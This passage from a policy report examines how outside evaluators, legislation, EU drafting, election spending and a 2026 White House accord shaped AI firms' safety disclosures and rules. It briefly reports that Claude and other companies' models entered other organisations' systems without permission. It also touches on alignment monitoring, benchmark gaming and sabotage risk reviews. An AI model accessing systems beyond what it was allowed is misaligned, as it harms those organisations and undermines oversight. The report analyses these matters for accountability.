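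That reason makes the company look responsible, so it deserves some doubt. But shelving a finished model is expensive, and a firm that only wanted good publicity could have found a cheaper way to get it. To judge the decision properly, outsiders would need the test results and the standard the model failed to meet.

### How much an evaluator can publish

Outside evaluators could supply that kind of evidence, but firms decide who gets access. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A month later, it announced unusually deep access for METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious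 actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, on different terms. METR (2025) examined the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The deepest investigation was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

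| Published | What METR saw | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, plus further private evidence | Parts of Anthropic's report, which METR thought the company was justified, on balance, in redacting |
| 2026, four-company pilot | Information from all four firms | Nothing more that was important to METR's conclusions, except where the report said so |
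| 20 October 2026 | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | No redactions to the review, though Anthropic could have vetoed it entirely |
| 5 November 2026 | Internal data, documents and staff interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Deeper access did not give the public more evidence. The October 2026 review drew on a single document and needed no redactions, whereas the November assessment drew on Anthropic's most valuable secrets. METR did gain the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers know that something important is missing. They might never have learned that under a veto.

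These reviews have changed what Anthropic publishes. In 2025, METR wrote that its exchanges with Anthropic led to several revisions of both the company's report and METR's own review. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. These are changes in disclosure, the second rung on the ladder of outcomes. The link between criticism and response is much clearer here than in most press cases because the evaluator took part in the process.

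### Inside the November assessment

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

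METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores:

| Analysis | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
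|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

These numbers alone don't show whether progress has doubled. METR had other evidence, but much of it is missing from the published version. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The absence of a bottleneck is one of the assessment's most worrying conclusions, and outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

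There are some reasons to trust this evidence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the staff were not simply confirming what they already believed.

But an evaluator that needs a firm's permission to return has a reason to be polite, even if it takes no money. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many authors include METR staff, describes four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

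### Two accounts of the same acceleration

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In the public version of the August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI in its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

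The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the sentence left out how close the estimate was to two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR said that the July models might have crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

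On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so the company could meet the threshold without accepting METR's view of the July models.

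The timing of the filing, five days after METR's publications, does not show that METR caused the statement. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's work, so it must have read it before the public did. The company also had its own data, and in August had privately considered it plausible that the acceleration exceeded two. A firm selling shares also has reason to be careful because it can be liable for misleading investors. Dated drafts of the filing could show whether METR's findings changed Anthropic's view.

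### Should the evidence be public?

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing details of what speeds it up could increase the danger. But the same information is valuable to competitors, so a company that cared only about profit would probably redact it too.

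Cotra argues that experts need to see the evidence because the science of AI risk is too immature for auditors to check claims against agreed standards. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Evaluators therefore rely heavily on judgement, which other researchers can't challenge without seeing the evidence.

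Liam Byrne, who chairs the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to request METR's unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

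Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material private, but asked Anthropic to share the report with the committee in confidence by 11 December. This would address most of the concern about helping competitors, provided the committee could keep the material secure. Committee members would probably need technical advisers to judge whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence, and the public would still have to rely on what the committee chose to disclose.

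## How civil society pressure has reached legislation

Civil society groups can influence AI firms indirectly by persuading legislators to pass a law. Officials then enforce it against every firm it covers, including firms nobody had complained about. The effect can outlast a reputational scare because firms must obey the law even after the campaign for it is forgotten. Repealing it takes another vote, and duties such as an annual review recur whether or not reporters are interested.

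Legislation is a slow route, though, and a governor can veto a bill, lobbyists can weaken it, or officials can fail to enforce it once it passes. Most of the world still has few binding rules on AI. Adams and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act accounts for roughly two thirds of the enforceable protections added since the first edition of their index.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

In California, an outside organisation can "sponsor" a bill by bringing the idea to a legislator and campaigning for it. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, had three civil society sponsors, which helped to shape it from the start: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode.

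OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that it would hurt start-ups and open models, and that the federal government should set safety rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI firms publicly backed the bill.

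Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In their final report, in June 2025, they favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener included these in a new bill, SB 53, sponsored by Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

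| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Much the same, for developers with annual revenue above \$500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
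| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Staff who report dangers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation that caused serious harm | \$1 million per violation |

SB 1047 mainly covered models that cost more than \$100 million to train, so its maximum fine for a harmful first violation would have been about \$10 million or more. Its provisions that could have stopped a release were also major losses. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Illinois later passed a law that requires audits.

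The new law turned several voluntary practices into duties. Large developers must now publish a safety framework, as they had promised in Seoul, and follow it. Every developer the law covers must publish a report with each new model, as many already did, and the largest must also state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law added some duties that firms had not clearly promised, such as summarizing for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

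Under SB 53, a firm that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge, since the company published its reasons.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, saying the bill would formalise what many leading developers already did. Several trade groups opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat firms that followed federal or European rules as compliant with California's.

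The sponsors of SB 53 can claim much of the credit for the law's existence. Two of them had backed the first bill, and they returned with another within months of the veto. They had less influence over the law's contents than Newsom and his experts, who did more to decide which ideas survived. The law also changed firms' behavior less than its list of duties suggests, since the most careful developers had little to change. It probably had more effect on firms such as Meta and xAI, which were slower to publish detailed frameworks, though approaching European deadlines may also have influenced them.

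### New York's RAISE Act

New York went through a similar process in less time. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to \$10 million for a first violation and \$30 million for later ones.

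Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The changes removed the ban on dangerous releases and reduced the maximum fines to \$1 million and \$3 million. The act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than SB 53's, and created an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

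In both states, campaigners persuaded the legislature to approve a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, but neither governor let the ban become law. The campaigners had more influence over legislators than over the governors, who had to consider that AI firms might invest elsewhere.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress can also override state laws. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that clause. Child-safety groups and other campaigners had opposed it, but so had governors and attorneys general from both parties, so civil society deserves only part of the credit.

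In December 2025, President Trump tried another way to override state AI laws. In an executive order, he directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress had still not passed an override by the November 2026 elections, when SB 53 had been in force for ten months.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes language on pre-emption, meaning that federal law would displace state law. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the new Congress to pass a tougher law within a few months, with mandatory testing and narrower pre-emption. A weak federal law with broad pre-emption would be the worst outcome for the campaigners, because it could cancel their gains in several states at once.

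### Who got to draft the European code

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice written after the Act passed explains how developers can meet them. Independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024 and involved nearly 1,000 participants, including people from companies, universities and civil society. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, after three public drafts.

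Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained in April 2025 that developers had much better access to the process. By their account, developers could attend special workshops with the experts who chaired it, while civil society groups mostly had to type questions during large online meetings and hope that other participants upvoted them.

The European Commission maintained that all participants had a fair opportunity to contribute. It could also cite the Act, which lets its AI Office invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society "may support the process". One practical reason for this distinction is that developers know best which tests are feasible. But they also gain the most from easy tests, so the chairs needed someone in the same room who could challenge them.

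The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gave campaigners a concrete grievance by moving large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks developers had to assess to an optional list. The final code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It also calls for outside evaluators in many cases. Officials will see far more than campaigners because developers must give the AI Office their full safety documents but need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to deal with the risks.

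Some firms also objected. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it. A firm that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

Civil society probably achieved more before the drafting of the code began. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted makers of general-purpose models to regulate themselves. The European Parliament, supported by campaigners and many scientists, insisted on binding duties. Parliament deserves most of the credit for those duties, without which the code would have been another voluntary commitment.

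### Money in the 2026 elections

By 2026 both sides of the American debate were trying to influence who was elected, as well as lobbying legislators already in office. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at \$72.3 million up to 6 November. The industry side spent \$27.9 million, and groups that favour tighter rules spent \$44.4 million, about 60% more. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker's total of \$79 million across 68 seats.

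| Groups | Main backers | What they want | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides the states | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
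| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make the AI industry's money politically toxic | Every candidate they targeted lost |

Gage counts eleven defeats in the perfect record shown in the last row, but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted, so only ten candidates lost. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the national swing to Democrats.

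Public First backed candidates of both parties on the same issue, so its record is a rough test of whether its support decided races. If it had, its Republicans should have done about as well as its Democrats. Its results instead split by party, which suggests that party mattered far more. Leading the Future's defeats are similarly weak evidence that voters punished its candidates over AI, especially because it had spent little on close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races.

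The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than \$8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about \$15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a victory for light regulation. Fortune (2026) concluded that month that AI companies were getting very little in return for the millions they spent.

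The evidence on how much voters cared about AI is less clear. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, because someone can care a lot about an issue and still vote for the party they always support. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, which had no candidates or party labels to complicate the choice.

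The elections may matter more for changing what politicians believe. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's money. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to prepare for hearings and subpoenas, and expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Scott Wiener won a San Francisco seat in that Congress with Public First's support.

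President Trump can still veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats had won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats by WilmerHale's count, with some races still undecided. They would need the votes of 12 Republicans in the Senate and about 34 in the House, perhaps fewer once the last races were called.

It is unclear how much of this civil society achieved, because so much of the money came from companies. Anthropic gave \$40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Gage, although Sledge reports that the company barred spending the money on elections. The New York primary was partly a contest between people who had made their fortunes at rival AI firms. The data centre votes were more clearly the work of local campaigners, but they limit where firms can build and do not regulate how firms test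 their models.

### What the White House accord adds

The accord of 29 September 2026 came from a government that did not want new rules. At its launch the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The text asks firms to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

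1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the firm who also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

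At first the accord had no dates. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and on 3 December it agreed deadlines with the six firms. Each firm must form its internal safety team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December. Stan reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The first deadline therefore requires firms only to hire people, and a firm could meet it with an auditor who starts work on 31 December and has not yet examined anything.

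| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16, in three rounds | 16 at the summit | 6 |
| Outside checks | Testing of models by outsiders, but no auditor | Left largely to each firm | An auditor or evaluator for every firm |
| Limits on release | None | Hold back models above set risk limits | None |
| Publication | Reports on what models can do | Safety frameworks | Not among the four layers |
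| Deadlines | None | February 2025 for frameworks | December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Penalties | None | None | None |

The accord is stronger than the earlier promises on who checks a firm's work, and the task force gives officials a regular chance to ask about progress. It is weaker on how firms must respond when an auditor finds something alarming. It says that firms should fix the problems they identify, but it doesn't require them to do so before a release. The accord in effect revives the annual audit that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but as a promise with no penalty for breaking it.

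The AI accord has layers of control similar to those that American listed companies have had over their accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. That law also set up a public board to inspect auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false reports. The accord has no such enforcement.

California could also act under SB 53 if a large developer misled the public about what its auditor had found on catastrophic risk. The law firm WilmerHale advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. This advice implies that public promises carry legal risk, and careful firms may respond by promising less.

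Civil society deserves only modest credit for the accord. Campaigners and AI employees had been asking for outside checks for years, with the support of most of the public, but the immediate cause was a series of accidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported similar incidents. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to those failures, and its first layer refers directly to models that hack. The public learned of many of these incidents from the firms rather than from watchdogs.

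The accord's signatories also disagree about its purpose. Basu reported that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Those who share Sacks's view can cite the accord as a reason not to legislate, pre-empting demand for legislation in the way the environmental experiments found. The election has made that argument harder to win in Congress.

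### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has been much more critical of binding rules that companies support. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people. Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Large firms may welcome burdensome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or they may steer legislators towards rules too weak to matter.

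SB 53 is a poor example of the first kind. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above \$500 million, and publishing a safety framework costs such a company very little. The objection would be stronger against a system that required government approval of each powerful model before release, because established firms could withstand long delays more easily than newcomers.

The second kind worried the experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked 17 specialists in AI policy how the industry influences regulation of general-purpose AI in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. They named these channels most often:

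| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from policymakers' deference to prestigious people and firms | 7 |
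| Media capture | Influencing how the press covers AI | 7 |

These numbers count the experts who raised each channel and don't measure how well it works. A channel that is easy to notice, such as lobbying, may come up more often than a subtler one with more effect. The study recorded opinions from a small sample in one country, so it can't show that industry influence changed any particular law. It also came out before the super PACs and the accord.

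Later events fit the experts' concern fairly well. California and New York dropped the clauses that most threatened firms, and in Brussels developers had meetings that their critics did not. But outsiders can't tell whether a governor dropped a clause because he found it unworkable or because he gave in to a lobbyist.

Campaign groups use some of the same channels as the firms. Encode and its partners set the agenda when they brought a bill to Wiener. Unlike the firms, they have no product to sell, which is a good reason to hear them but not to accept every clause they write.

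Dated drafts make it easier to tell influence from honest compromise. Anyone can compare the successive versions of SB 1047 and SB 53 with the letters that companies and campaigners sent at the time. The public saw the accord only after it was signed, so outsiders can't tell which company asked for which words or which proposals were removed.
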